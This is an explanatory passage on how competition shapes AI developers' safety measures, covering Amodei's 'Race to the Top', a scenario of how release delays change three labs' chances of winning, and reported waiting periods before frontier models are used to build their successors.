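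Some safeguards help a developer compete. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Good practices attract staff and customers, and other companies can copy published safety techniques. Amodei says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible for safeguards whose drawbacks are smaller than the benefit of the staff they attract. Better staff won't make up for a safeguard that causes a developer to lose its market. Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

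Free safety measures leave some risks that a developer can reduce only by giving up performance or time. The developer can offset some of these losses with money, for example by buying more computing to make up for lost performance. Delay is harder to offset because it directly gives rivals a head start. The harm may also be permanent, since a race for market leadership may end before the developer can make up the lost time. By contrast, the extra regret that a baseline constraint adds becomes negligible over a long enough run.

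In Gan's scenario, each of three equal labs has a 33.3 percent chance of winning. If only one lab arrives 14 days late, its chance falls to 32.6 percent. A 90-day delay lowers it to 28.6 percent, and four such delays in a row lower it to about 17 percent. If all three labs are equally late, each still has a 33.3 percent chance.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. So a company can bear some delay alone, particularly if it is ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. But Parekh also reports that Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's current wait.
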